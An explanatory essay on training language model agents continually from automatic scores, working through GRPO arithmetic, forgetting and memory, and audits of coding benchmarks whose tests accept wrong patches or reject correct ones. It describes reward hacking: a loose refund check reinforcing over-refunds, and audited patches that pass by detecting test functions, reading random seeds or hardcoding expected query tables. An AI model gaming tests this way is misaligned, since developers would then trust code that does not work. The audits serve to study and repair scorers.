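# Automatic scoring as the feedback for continual learning in language model agents

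## How an agent learns from scored episodes

A language model agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a company database. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) describes today's models as largely static once deployed. An agent that mishandles some kind of request in its first week will therefore probably still mishandle it in its tenth. Continual learning is the attempt to fix this by repeatedly changing the agent after release, based on its own work, so that it gains new skills without losing old ones.

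Current agents are still weak at it. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested 17 pairings of a model with agent software on 120 tasks, each a ladder of five professional assignments that build on one another. The models' parameters stayed frozen, but the agents could carry notes and reusable procedures from task to task. The best pairing, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try after a failure. (A failed assignment locks the later ones, so the first figure also counts as failures assignments that the agent never reached.)

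### The loop

A customer writes to an online shop's support agent, saying that the lamp in her order arrived cracked and asking for her money back. The lamp cost $40; a rug in the same order cost $90 and is fine. The agent looks up the order, reads the return policy, calls the refund tool and writes a reply. Everything from her message to the final state of the shop's records is one episode.

A scorer then gives the episode a number. In this case, the scorer might be a short program that checks the refunds table and returns 1 if it finds a $40 refund for this order and 0 if it doesn't. An update uses that number to change the agent. The changed agent then handles the next customer, and that episode is scored too.

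*Continual Learning Exam* puts the loop in one line:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, s is whatever the agent keeps outside the model, such as notes, e is the experience (the record of the episodes plus any scores or other feedback), and U is the update rule. The subscripts matter because the experience used in the tenth update comes from an agent that the first nine have shaped. An early scoring mistake can therefore affect later data as well as later behaviour.

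### Two places to store what the agent learned

A weight update changes θ, which is either all of the model's parameters or a small added set called an adapter (commonly LoRA). Afterwards the agent handles lamp refunds differently without a reminder in its instructions, and the change may carry over to requests unlike any past episode.

Training an agent by updating its weights is expensive. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that WebRL, a web agent trained this way, cost about $9,900. Their own method, which stores experience in a memory and leaves the weights unchanged, cost $290. An agent that learned nothing cost $200, so the learning added about $90. The memory agent also succeeded more often on a held-out set of web tasks, 60% against 46%, but it ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and WebRL ran on Llama 3.1 70B, so the gap may reflect the model as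 well as the method.

Weight updates also cause forgetting, the loss of earlier skill through later training. A month of refund training may leave the agent worse at answering questions about delivery. Safety behaviour can suffer too. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) included two safety datasets in their tests because fine-tuning so often erodes what those datasets measure. An update meant only for refunds could make the agent less likely to refuse requests it should refuse, so each new version needs a fresh safety evaluation before customers use it. Bad lessons are also hard to remove. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that once training has spread an experience across the weights, tracing or deleting it is much harder than in an external store. The shop can go back to last week's model, but it then loses the week's good lessons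 as well.

Low-rank adapters such as LoRA reduce forgetting somewhat because they change the model less. Forgetting grows with how much an update changes the model, according to research summarised in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026).

A memory update changes s but not the model. After a failed refund, the agent might store the line "count the return window from the delivery date, not the order date" and retrieve it when a similar request arrives. A person can read, correct or delete that line. The update requires no training run, and the model keeps its old skills.

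Most problems come from retrieval or the quality of the notes. The agent may retrieve a lesson for a task where it doesn't belong. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent whose repair rule for boundary conditions later enters its prompts for sorting problems, because all tasks share one memory. As the store grows, a good note can also rank so low in the search results that the agent never sees it again, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls functional forgetting. Notes also go stale, so if the shop shortens its return window from 30 days to 14, every stored line that mentions 30 days can mislead the agent.

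Some notes are wrong from the start. Li and colleagues tested Reflexion, in which the agent writes a reflection after each episode and consults it in later attempts, on a map website. By the fifth attempt at each task, the agent succeeded 27.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% for an agent that learned nothing. Li and colleagues blame misleading feedback, though reflection helped on most of the other sites. They also warn that a store of real episodes may hold sensitive information about users. A refund agent's episodes, for example, would contain names, addresses and purchases.

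### Training on accepted episodes

The simplest way to use scores is as a filter. The shop collects a batch of episodes, discards those the scorer rejected, and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the rest, as if a human expert had written them.

The version of the model that produces the batch affects the results. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared two forms of this filter on a small mathematics model. In one, every training answer came from the model before training began. In the other, the answers came from the current model, so they changed as it improved. Data produced by the current version of the model being trained are called on-policy. The two forms did about equally well early on, when the current model still resembled the starting one, but the on-policy form did clearly better later.

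Filtering wastes the failures, though. If the agent refuses the lamp refund in five of eight attempts, those five episodes contain a good deal of information about what not to do, but the model isn't trained on them.

### The group-relative rule

Reinforcement learning uses the failures too. It raises the probability of what the agent did in high-scoring episodes and lowers the probability of what it did in low-scoring ones. That requires some standard for high and low, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the rule set out in *DeepSeekMath*, takes the standard from the agent's other attempts at the same task:

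advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the agent attempts the lamp request eight times. Twice it refunds exactly $40. Five times it refuses, having counted the return window from the wrong date, and once it refunds the whole $130 order. The scorer gives two 1s and six 0s. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each accepted episode gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each rejected one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The two positive values and the six negative ones cancel exactly. (Some versions divide by the sample standard deviation, as *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does; the figures then come to +1.62 and −0.54.)

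In the standard outcome-scored form, every token the model wrote in an episode receives that episode's advantage. This is crude for an agent, because an episode that ended in a refused refund may have begun with a sensible look at the order record, and training makes that step less likely along with the mistake that followed.

The same arithmetic for other results in a group of eight:

| Episodes accepted | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
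|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | +0 | none rejected |

In the top and bottom rows every score equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The formula would then give 0/0, but implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage zero. The agent therefore learns nothing from a group in which it got everything right or everything wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, generalise this for pass-or-fail scores by proving that the update from one group equals the standard deviation of its scores multiplied by the difference between the average direction that favours the accepted episodes and the average direction that favours the rejected ones. The multiplier is largest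 when half the episodes pass.

Unanimous groups are common. If the agent succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts, that is about 10% at a success rate of 25%, and 66% at a success rate of either 5% or 95%, so an agent that has nearly mastered refunds gets little further training from them. On a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups of eight at 44%. Larger groups help only to a limited extent. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* calculates that at a success rate of one in 10,000, even groups of 128 attempts produce no update 98.7% of the time.

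In practice, a real customer asks for her refund only once. The shop must either rerun the request eight times against a copy of its database, with a stand-in for the customer, or use a learning rule that works with a single attempt.

*DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO, which is more complex than plain filtering, outperformed the on-policy filter, and attributes this to GRPO's ability to penalise bad answers and reward good ones by differing amounts. I would be cautious about that comparison, if only because the filter took its scores from a rule and GRPO took its scores from a trained reward model, so both the learning method and the source of the scores differed.

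### Writing a lesson to memory

A score can also guide what the agent writes down. After each episode, a language model reads the record and the score, then drafts a note on what worked or what to avoid next time. *Learning on the Job* (2026) follows this general approach, using a frozen model, an external memory, and feedback from outcome verdicts and later corrections.

Li and colleagues record the situation and action at each step, along with a number for how well things went from there. When a similar situation comes up, the software compares the average result of each possible action with the overall average and adjusts the model's probabilities accordingly. This comparison works like an advantage, but uses past episodes instead of a fresh group. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can only choose among actions the model already proposes, and that the agent's choices may get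 worse if the language model that scores the steps credits the wrong one.

### How much the agent forgets

The choice between these methods also affects how well a model keeps its old skills. Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on one task and measured how their performance on others changed. When Llama 3.1 8B learned an arithmetic game by fine-tuning on correct answers from a larger model, it gained 25.5 points on the game but lost an average of 36.4 on the other tasks. With GRPO, it gained 60.4 points on the game and lost nothing on the others. On instruction following, fine-tuning gained more than GRPO (25.2 points against 18.4) but lost more on other tasks (27.8 points against 3.4).

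On-policy data seem to account for most of the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model only on its own correct answers, sampling new answers as training proceeded. This preserved old skills about as well as GRPO did, so the penalties for failure can't be what protects them. Chen and colleagues found that training on filtered answers collected once, from the starting model, still caused severe forgetting, while collecting a new batch at the start of each pass through the data caused little or none. Filtering can therefore be a reasonable choice for the shop if it keeps collecting new episodes from the current agent.

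The two groups disagree about why on-policy training causes less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how far the model's output probabilities move on the new task, and that on-policy training moves them less. Chen and colleagues report that this relationship does not always hold in their experiments. Both groups worked with small models and one new task at a time, so neither result covers an agent updated every night for a year.

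*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a precaution that takes little compute. The latest model attempts a few old tasks, and its answers that score well are mixed into the next round of training.

### Programs as scorers, and their two errors

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a training stage in which a plain program gave a reward only when it confirmed the answer, in areas such as mathematics and precise instruction following. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes that stage as small, with about 10,000 prompts, and as a precursor of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular by pairing such rewards with GRPO.

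A program can still score an episode wrongly. Its score only estimates the true outcome, which is whether the agent did the task as the person wanted. Here, that means the customer got her $40 back through the payment method she used. A false positive is a failed episode that the scorer accepts. If the shop's program checks only that the order has a refund, the $130 refund passes. A false negative is a successful episode that the scorer rejects. If the customer paid partly with a gift card and the agent correctly returns $15 to that card and $25 to her bank card, a program that looks for a single $40 refund gives the episode a 0. Gupta and Joshi define the false positive rate as a share of failed episodes and the false negative rate as a share of successful ones. Subtracting both rates from 1 gives the Youden index, which measures how informative the scorer is.

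With the loose check, three of the eight lamp episodes pass instead of two. The mean score rises to 0.375 and each accepted episode gets an advantage of +1.29, so training reinforces refunding the whole order as strongly as refunding only the lamp. The effect can be worse on a harder request. If all eight attempts fail, a correct scorer produces no update, but a scorer that wrongly accepts one gives that failure an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. False negatives also distort training. In the lamp example, if the scorer rejects one of the two correct refunds, that episode gets −0.38 and training makes the correct behaviour less likely.

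Filtering would add the $130 refund to the training set as an example to imitate. A memory would record it as good practice, though a person could at least find the note and delete it. If over-refunding keeps scoring well, repeated updates can turn a one-time mistake into regular behavior, which is a simple form of reward hacking.

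## Why the score must be automatic, and what else it needs

Suppose the shop belongs to a large company whose agents finish 1,000 episodes an hour. A reviewer might need 10 minutes per episode to read the record, check the order and decide whether the customer got what she was owed. Scoring every episode by hand would then take about 167 reviewer-hours for each hour the agents run. If the agents run around the clock and reviewers work 40-hour weeks, the company needs 700 reviewers. Both the episode rate and the review time are assumptions, and the number of reviewers is proportional to each. At one minute per episode the company needs 70 reviewers, and at an hour, which reviewing a long coding task could easily take, it needs 4,200.

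A single pass or fail carries little information, so learning takes many of them, which limits how much review time a company can save by scoring only a sample. Suppose an update raises the agent's true success rate from 68% to 70%. For that gain to equal two standard errors, the company needs about 4,300 scored episodes from each version, or roughly 1,400 hours of review for one comparison. Training needs scored episodes too. Dividing 1,000 episodes into groups of eight gives 125 groups. If all eight scores matched in 44% of the groups, the share Bay and Yearick estimated for their mathematics problems, 55 groups would change nothing, and reviewers would have spent 73 hours on them.

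If a small shop gets 20 requests a day, one person can review them all in under three and a half hours a day, but collecting 4,300 episodes takes seven months.

Nor can reviewers build up a stock of verdicts and keep reusing it. Because training works best on on-policy data, every update makes the older verdicts less useful. If the agent changes daily and reviews take a week, each verdict describes an agent seven versions old. (Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, has updated one of its models from production data as often as every five hours.)

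Reviewers can't score every episode at this volume, but people still write the checks, label the examples that calibrate a judge model, and audit the results. Auditing 1% of episodes in the large company would occupy about two reviewers at a time and cover 240 episodes a day, enough to estimate a 10% error rate to within about four percentage points. Customers also supply verdicts, without extra work for anyone, when the software records a complaint or a repeated request.

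### What makes a task easy to check

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025), argues that this asymmetry has become one of the most important ideas in AI. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. Checking every fact in a newspaper article, though, may take longer than writing it. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how checkable the task is. I read "proportional" as a rule of thumb, since neither quantity has a unit of measurement.

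Wei breaks checkability down into five properties, which NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, a Chinese commentary on the essay, sets out one by one. The shop's refund check has some of them:

| Property | What it requires | The shop's refund check |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | There is a right and a wrong answer | The order and the return policy settle most cases |
| Speed | One check takes seconds | A database query is faster than that |
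| Scalability | Many answers can go through the check at once | The shop can run thousands of queries in parallel |
| Low noise | The verdict closely tracks real quality | Weak if the check accepts any refund, including the $130 one |
| Continuous reward | The scores can rank answers from better to worse | Missing, because every episode gets 1 or 0 |

A continuous reward would help with groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. If all eight attempts at a refund fail, but one identifies the right item and scores 0.1 while the rest score 0, the group is no longer tied. GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65, the same as a full success would have received, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores. A graded score can therefore let the model learn from a group of failures, but it can also turn a tiny and possibly meaningless difference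 into a strong training signal.

How easy a task is to check also depends on preparation. NOTA6 points out that a competition problem becomes easy to check once somebody has written down the answer, and a program once it has thorough tests. The shop can make refunds easy to check by deciding in advance what the database should contain after each one.

Low noise at the start of training doesn't guarantee low noise later. Suppose the agent refunds the whole order in one episode out of 100, and the check wrongly accepts those refunds but makes no other mistakes. The check is then right 99% of the time. If training increases whole-order refunds to half of all episodes, the same check is wrong half the time. A score for continual learning therefore has to stay accurate on the behaviour it encourages, which is a stronger requirement than any of Wei's five.

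### Repeating the same task

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, thinks a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that many attempts can run in parallel against a simulator that behaves the same way each time (*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel, 2026). Coding is grindable because a thousand agents can each get an identical copy of a repository with the same missing feature.

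Patel's main example of a task that doesn't qualify is computer use, meaning work through ordinary websites and applications. It is often easy to check whether the agent ordered the right item from Etsy or submitted a tax return, but he says progress has been much slower than in coding and mathematics. He thinks this is partly because a thousand agents can't practise the same Amazon checkout, since Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build clones of popular sites, but that currently takes a lot of labour.

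The example is suggestive, but Patel himself mentions two other possible explanations: models see less high-quality visual data in their initial training, and video fills up the context window (the text and images a model can take in at once) faster than text. Patel expects coding agents to become good enough to build accurate clones themselves. If computer use then improves quickly, without much change in visual data or context length, his own explanation will look much more plausible.

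Repetition helps because it separates the effect of the agent's choices from that of the task's difficulty. If half the shop's requests are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 20% success rate, the overall average is 0.55. Over many copies of one hard request, a success is 0.80 above that request's average and a failure is 0.20 below it. If every request comes only once, the shop might compare each result with the overall average instead. A hard success then counts for +0.45, the same as an easy one, and a hard failure counts for −0.55.

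These distortions cancel out over enough episodes, but they add noise until then. The variance left in the scores is about 0.25 instead of 0.125, so the shop needs roughly twice as many episodes. A busy shop can collect that many. The harder tasks Patel describes are building a business, winning a court case and getting a candidate elected, where there are few attempts to average over and the result may take months or years. He concludes that agents will need to learn from far fewer examples.

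### Agents that inherit their own mistakes

*Persistent Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula*, by Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, describes the work needed to start a robot's every attempt from the same state. Somebody has to build equipment that puts everything back, or stand by and do it by hand. Software is easy to reset, but resetting it can hide a problem, because a deployed agent usually has to work with the results of its earlier actions.

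*SWE-Residual* (2026) tests coding agents on this directly. One agent attempts a task, declares it complete and fails the hidden tests. A second agent then gets the same request but starts from the state the first one left behind. In the shop, the second agent might start with an order whose refund has already been issued to the wrong card.

*No Reset*, by Romain Froger and co-authors, studies longer chains of tasks, as Voss reports in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (2026). It turns two existing benchmarks into sequences in which the conversation, memory, files and earlier actions carry over from one task to the next. One is GAIA2, which simulates everyday applications such as email and calendars and normally runs each scenario in its own isolated container, according to *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026). The other is SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 coding tasks. Agents that did well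 on separate tasks became less reliable in the sequences. Training on whole sequences, which Froger and co-authors call Seq-RL, improved reliability and carried over to other kinds of task without further training. Voss gives no figures for either effect, so it's hard to say how much a shop would gain.

*CRONOS* (2026) measured the effect of reset frequency during training, though in robot arms rather than language model agents. Policies trained with frequent and with rarer resets did about equally well on the first of four consecutive tasks. On the second, the OpenVLA model succeeded 40% of the time after training with rarer resets, against 26% with frequent ones, and the relative gap had grown by the fourth task.

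Carrying state forward can also help an agent. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) ran five agents on streams of research tasks, both with state kept from earlier tasks and from a fresh start. Each agent converged on a solution sooner, on average, when it kept its state, but the effect on final scores varied a lot between agents and kinds of task.

*LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long data analyses, wiped the environment once partway through. The wipe helped on tasks where the agent did badly without it and hurt on tasks where the agent did well. Some of that pattern could be chance, because the benchmark sorted tasks by the same results it used as the baseline. A task selected for an unusually bad run tends to score better on a second run, whatever changes in between.

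Training for persistence can still be repeatable. The shop could copy its database, run the agent through 20 requests without a reset, and restore the copy only before the next attempt at the whole sequence. But eight attempts then take 160 episodes, and a mistake on the third request may not cause trouble until the fifteenth, so it is harder to tell which action caused it.

### Could a longer context replace updates?

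Patel also describes the best-known objection to updating agents after release. A new employee may need six months to become useful, but if a model could hold six months of work in its context window, it could learn the job without any change to its weights. Training is inefficient, but developers pay for it once and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

Patel gives several replies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told him that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills from short tasks don't fully transfer to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. He also argues that a growing record takes more and more computing resources to keep, and that compressing experience into weights may help a model generalise.

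Some evidence suggests that a longer context alone isn't enough. The Decoder's *Meta AI uses a second AI agent as a memory coach* describes agents that noticed a constraint and later violated it, or repeated a command that had just failed, sometimes with the relevant information still in the context window. Meta's researchers found that access to longer histories didn't solve this. Their remedy was a second agent that keeps organised notes and decides when to issue a reminder, so the result is evidence against relying on raw context but little evidence on whether weight updates are necessary.

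Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence, shares Patel's view that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck. But Amodei has said the problem may be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The scores on *Continual Learning Exam* suggest that agents with frozen weights have not yet solved the problem.

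Yanxi Chen and six co-authors (2026) propose a compromise called "Connect the Dots". They use reinforcement learning to train the model on long sequences in which it alternates between solving tasks and revising its notes about the environment. After release, only the notes change.

Even if one of these approaches removes the need for weight updates, the agent still has to know which attempts worked. Without reliable feedback, its notes can do more harm than good, as Reflexion's did on the map website. The agent would need fewer scores, though, because it can write a useful note after a single clear failure.

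### Signals from the world

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton expect agents to move beyond human judgement in what they call the "era of experience" (2025). Agents would learn over long streams of interaction, from rewards based on the effects of their actions. They contrast this with human prejudgement, in which a person rates an action before its consequences are known. *Experience Is More Than Reward* gives their example of a health agent that observes whether a user's sleep improved.

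This is also a reason to score automatically, but using outcomes in the world instead of a person's opinion. Such a score would catch mistakes that look fine to a reviewer. But sleep takes weeks to measure and changes for many reasons, and no one can replay the same month with different advice. An agent could also exploit the chosen measurement. If it were scored on hours of recorded sleep, it could do well by persuading the user to lie still with the tracker on.

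*Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that an account centred on reward leaves out the great deal that people learn from each other through language. A customer who writes "you refunded the rug as well" tells the agent what went wrong, and a score of 0 would leave out most of that information.

### From a log to a training example

Deployment produces plenty of logs, but turning them into good training examples is still an unsolved problem. Say a shop's agent refunds a customer for a damaged lamp and she never writes back. She may be satisfied, or she may have given up. If she complains a week later, the shop knows the episode failed but not which step was at fault. It could ask a model to review the record and score each step, but it has no reliable way to check those scores either. The shop also has to decide whether the lesson applies to this customer, to damaged lamps or to every refund.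 Training on all the logs can degrade the agent's old skills as easily as it adds new ones.

The last of these problems may be the easiest to solve. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained three robot models on one task after another, using reinforcement learning and small adapters, and found little or no forgetting. They credit the combination of a large pretrained model, adapters and on-policy data. But their benchmarks supplied the rewards, and customer service logs usually don't include any.

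The scores in the eight cases that follow differ in how well they meet five conditions:

- Informative: successful episodes reliably score higher than failed ones.
- Frequent: enough episodes get a score for a real improvement to stand out from chance.
- Timely: the score arrives before the agent has changed much.
- Repeatable: the agent can attempt the same task, or the same sequence of tasks, many times from the same starting state.
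- Hard to exploit: the score still tracks the true outcome after the agent has trained on it.

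## Coding agents scored by test suites

A programmer who fixes a bug usually adds a test, a short piece of code that runs the repaired function and compares the result with the right answer. The test catches the bug if someone accidentally reintroduces it. Researchers also use these tests to score coding agents that attempt the same fixes.

### From a bug fix to a task

Suppose the shop's refund software counts the return window from the order date, although the policy says it starts at delivery. An employee reports the problem in an issue, a post on the project's bug tracker. A programmer responds with a pull request, a proposed change that contains the fix and some new tests. To turn this history into a task, a researcher copies the repository (the project's files) as it was just before the fix. This version is called the base commit, and the researcher packs it into a container with everything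 it needs to run. The agent gets the container and the issue, and submits its code changes as a patch. It doesn't see the programmer's fix or the new tests.

A program then runs the hidden tests on the patched code. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which describes the repair of a widely used benchmark, lists two kinds of tests for each task. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the base commit and pass after the fix. For example, a test might create an order placed 35 days ago and delivered 20 days ago, and check that a 30-day return window still covers it. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the fix, so they catch a patch that breaks something else, such as delivery quotes. The patch scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

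Gupta and Joshi explain that scores from programs spread quickly because they are cheap, they need no human annotation, and researchers widely assumed they were hard to game. Repository tests have the further advantage that someone wrote them for a purpose other than scoring agents, about a problem that someone wanted fixed. The tasks are also grindable, in Patel's sense.

According to *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), collections built from GitHub accept a task after checking only that the original code fails the tests and that the programmer's fix, called the reference fix, passes them. This shows that an agent can pass the tests, but they may still reject other correct fixes or accept wrong ones.

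### Correct fixes that fail

If the hidden test for the return window calls a helper function that the programmer happened to name `days_since_delivery`, an agent that puts the same calculation elsewhere scores 0. The agent couldn't have known about the function because the issue didn't mention it.

OpenAI tried to remove flawed tasks from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark drawn from 12 Python repositories. Experienced engineers screened 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each, and OpenAI released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified in 2024. OpenAI reversed its view of this benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that at least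 59.4% of the 138 tasks had tests that reject correct solutions.

The 138 tasks don't represent the other 362, because OpenAI selected hard tasks and a faulty test makes a task hard. But 59.4% of the 138 are faulty, which is 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the full set of 500 is faulty.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). An automated filter checked all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Investigator agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their verdicts put the number at 249 (34.1%). Most of the faults penalize correct solutions, because the tests enforce unstated details or the instructions omit a requirement or mislead.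 The engineers found tests that check too little on 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

Benchmarks get more scrutiny than training data, but Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a training collection. They had two language models examine each check in the fail-to-pass tests for requirements that the issue left undetermined. A flagged check counted only if a coding agent could write an alternative fix that followed the issue but failed the tests. Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) had such a check. The true share of faulty tasks may be somewhat lower, because a model judged whether each alternative fix was reasonable. When two of the researchers reviewed 45 flagged checks without knowing the verdicts, both judged the requirement undetermined in 33.

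### Wrong fixes that pass

Rajan looked for the opposite error by asking a language model for patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. The model received the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and proposed up to three patches per task. Rajan ran these in each task's container. When one passed, a second program compared its behaviour with that of the reference fix on 6 to 12 inputs. The sample was the first 50 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which come from only two of its 12 repositories, minus one task whose reference fix failed in Rajan's setup.

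| Attacking model | Tasks that accept a patch behaving differently from the reference fix | Tasks where the difference appears on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (mean of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference fix (mean of three runs) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is safer because a patch can differ from the reference fix on some obscure input and still be valid. Blatant cases are easy to recognise, though. One patch left the bug in place except when it detected a call from one of the two test functions.

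An earlier version of the audit put Sonnet 4's rate at 28.6%, and Gupta and Joshi, among others, cite it as 28.5%. Rajan has since lowered it to 22.4%, because on three of the 14 tasks the attacker had passed only by submitting the reference fix. On R2E-Gym, a training collection, between 2 and 4 of 16 usable tasks accepted a wrong patch. Rajan can't give an exact count because the run saved only excerpts of the attacker's files.

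These rates measure what the tests would let through if an agent tried to cheat. To measure what they let through in practice, Rajan used 5,016 episodes on which the SWE-smith project had fine-tuned a coding agent. The project had kept each episode because its patch passed the tests, the filtering method described earlier. Rajan checked 873 patches that were not identical to the reference fix. Of these, 19.4% gave a different answer on a case described in the issue, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. One of them detected the test's random seeds and returned answers from a stored table. The same procedure gave 5.4% for R2E-Gym's training episodes and 2.3% for a newer NVIDIA dataset, but no person checked any of the model's verdicts.

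Zhang and colleagues report a much higher figure for SWE-Gym, where 26.1% of the distinct passing patches from a 9-billion-parameter model were wrong. They counted any patch that broke existing behaviour as wrong, while Rajan counted only patches that failed on a case from the issue, so the two figures are hard to compare.

The share of accepted patches that are wrong also depends on the agent's skill. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct patch and 5% of wrong ones. If an agent solves 10 tasks out of 100, the suite also accepts 4.5 of its 90 failures on average, so 31% of the accepted patches are wrong. If the agent solves 90, the share falls to 0.6%. The same tests therefore leave a larger share of wrong patches in a weak agent's training data than in a strong one's.

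### Adding more tests

The obvious remedy is to write stricter tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of SWE-bench Verified. The stricter tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed, and the top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

Stricter tests can also reject more correct fixes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests on 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests required behaviour specific to the reference fix. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block the cheating patches, 61.9% of the tests that ran properly failed on the reference fix. That error is at least easy to catch by running every new test on the reference fix before using it.

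Test suites can accept wrong patches even after people have carefully repaired them. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Rajan then tried to get wrong patches accepted on 100 of the 642 tasks in the repaired version, allowing one attempt per task without access to the tests and one with access. Wrong patches passed on 23 tasks. One was supposed to rewrite database queries but consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

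### What rejecting correct fixes does to training

A common precaution is to drop every task that the model never solves, but the faulty tasks this removes have almost no effect on training with GRPO, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. In the sample that Zhang and colleagues trained on, 74% of the never-solved tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks that the model sometimes solved. These faulty never-solved tasks made up 11.1% of the groups but only 0.9% of the groups that changed the model.

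The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves pass this filter, and they made up 19.5% of the groups that changed the model. In one of these tasks, the model had to add a warning that a feature was going away. The issue didn't give the wording, but the hidden test required the original programmer's exact sentence. All eight attempts added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the sentence scored 1, so each got an advantage of +1.73, like the two correct refunds in the lamp example. Four others failed only because of their wording, and training made them less likely.

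To measure the harm, Zhang and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter model on 512 original tasks and, separately, on 512 audited tasks of matching difficulty. The model trained on audited tasks scored higher on held-out tasks, by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Dropping the never-solved tasks from the original set did not produce a similar gain. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each set had three training runs and the results overlapped on each benchmark, though both benchmarks showed an improvement.

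Tests meant to reject wrong patches were also added to 143 of the audited tasks. They caught about a quarter of the wrong patches that the original tests had accepted, and the training score on those tasks dropped by about 13 points. Held-out scores did not detectably change. But the held-out benchmarks still use their original tests, which also accept some wrong patches, so the agent could have learned to write fewer wrong patches without any change in its held-out scores.

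### An experiment with leaky tests

Chuyifei Zhang, who had no part in the SWE-Gym audit, avoided that problem in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) by scoring the held-out tasks with stricter tests. The experiment used MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 extra tests per exercise.

Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways, rewarding one arm for passing the original, leaky tests and the other for passing the extra tests. The arms were otherwise identical, each using GRPO with groups of eight on 250 exercises for 400 training steps, repeated with five random seeds. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons and the rules for judging them. One rule was that the leaky arm would count as no worse if the data ruled out a 1.5-point disadvantage in held-out performance.

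The arm trained with the leaky tests scored 8.37 points higher than the other arm in training. On 292 held-out exercises, where both arms faced the extra tests, it scored 0.20 points lower, with a 90% interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher. Both arms improved on the starting model. The leaky tests therefore inflated the training score without measurably reducing skill.

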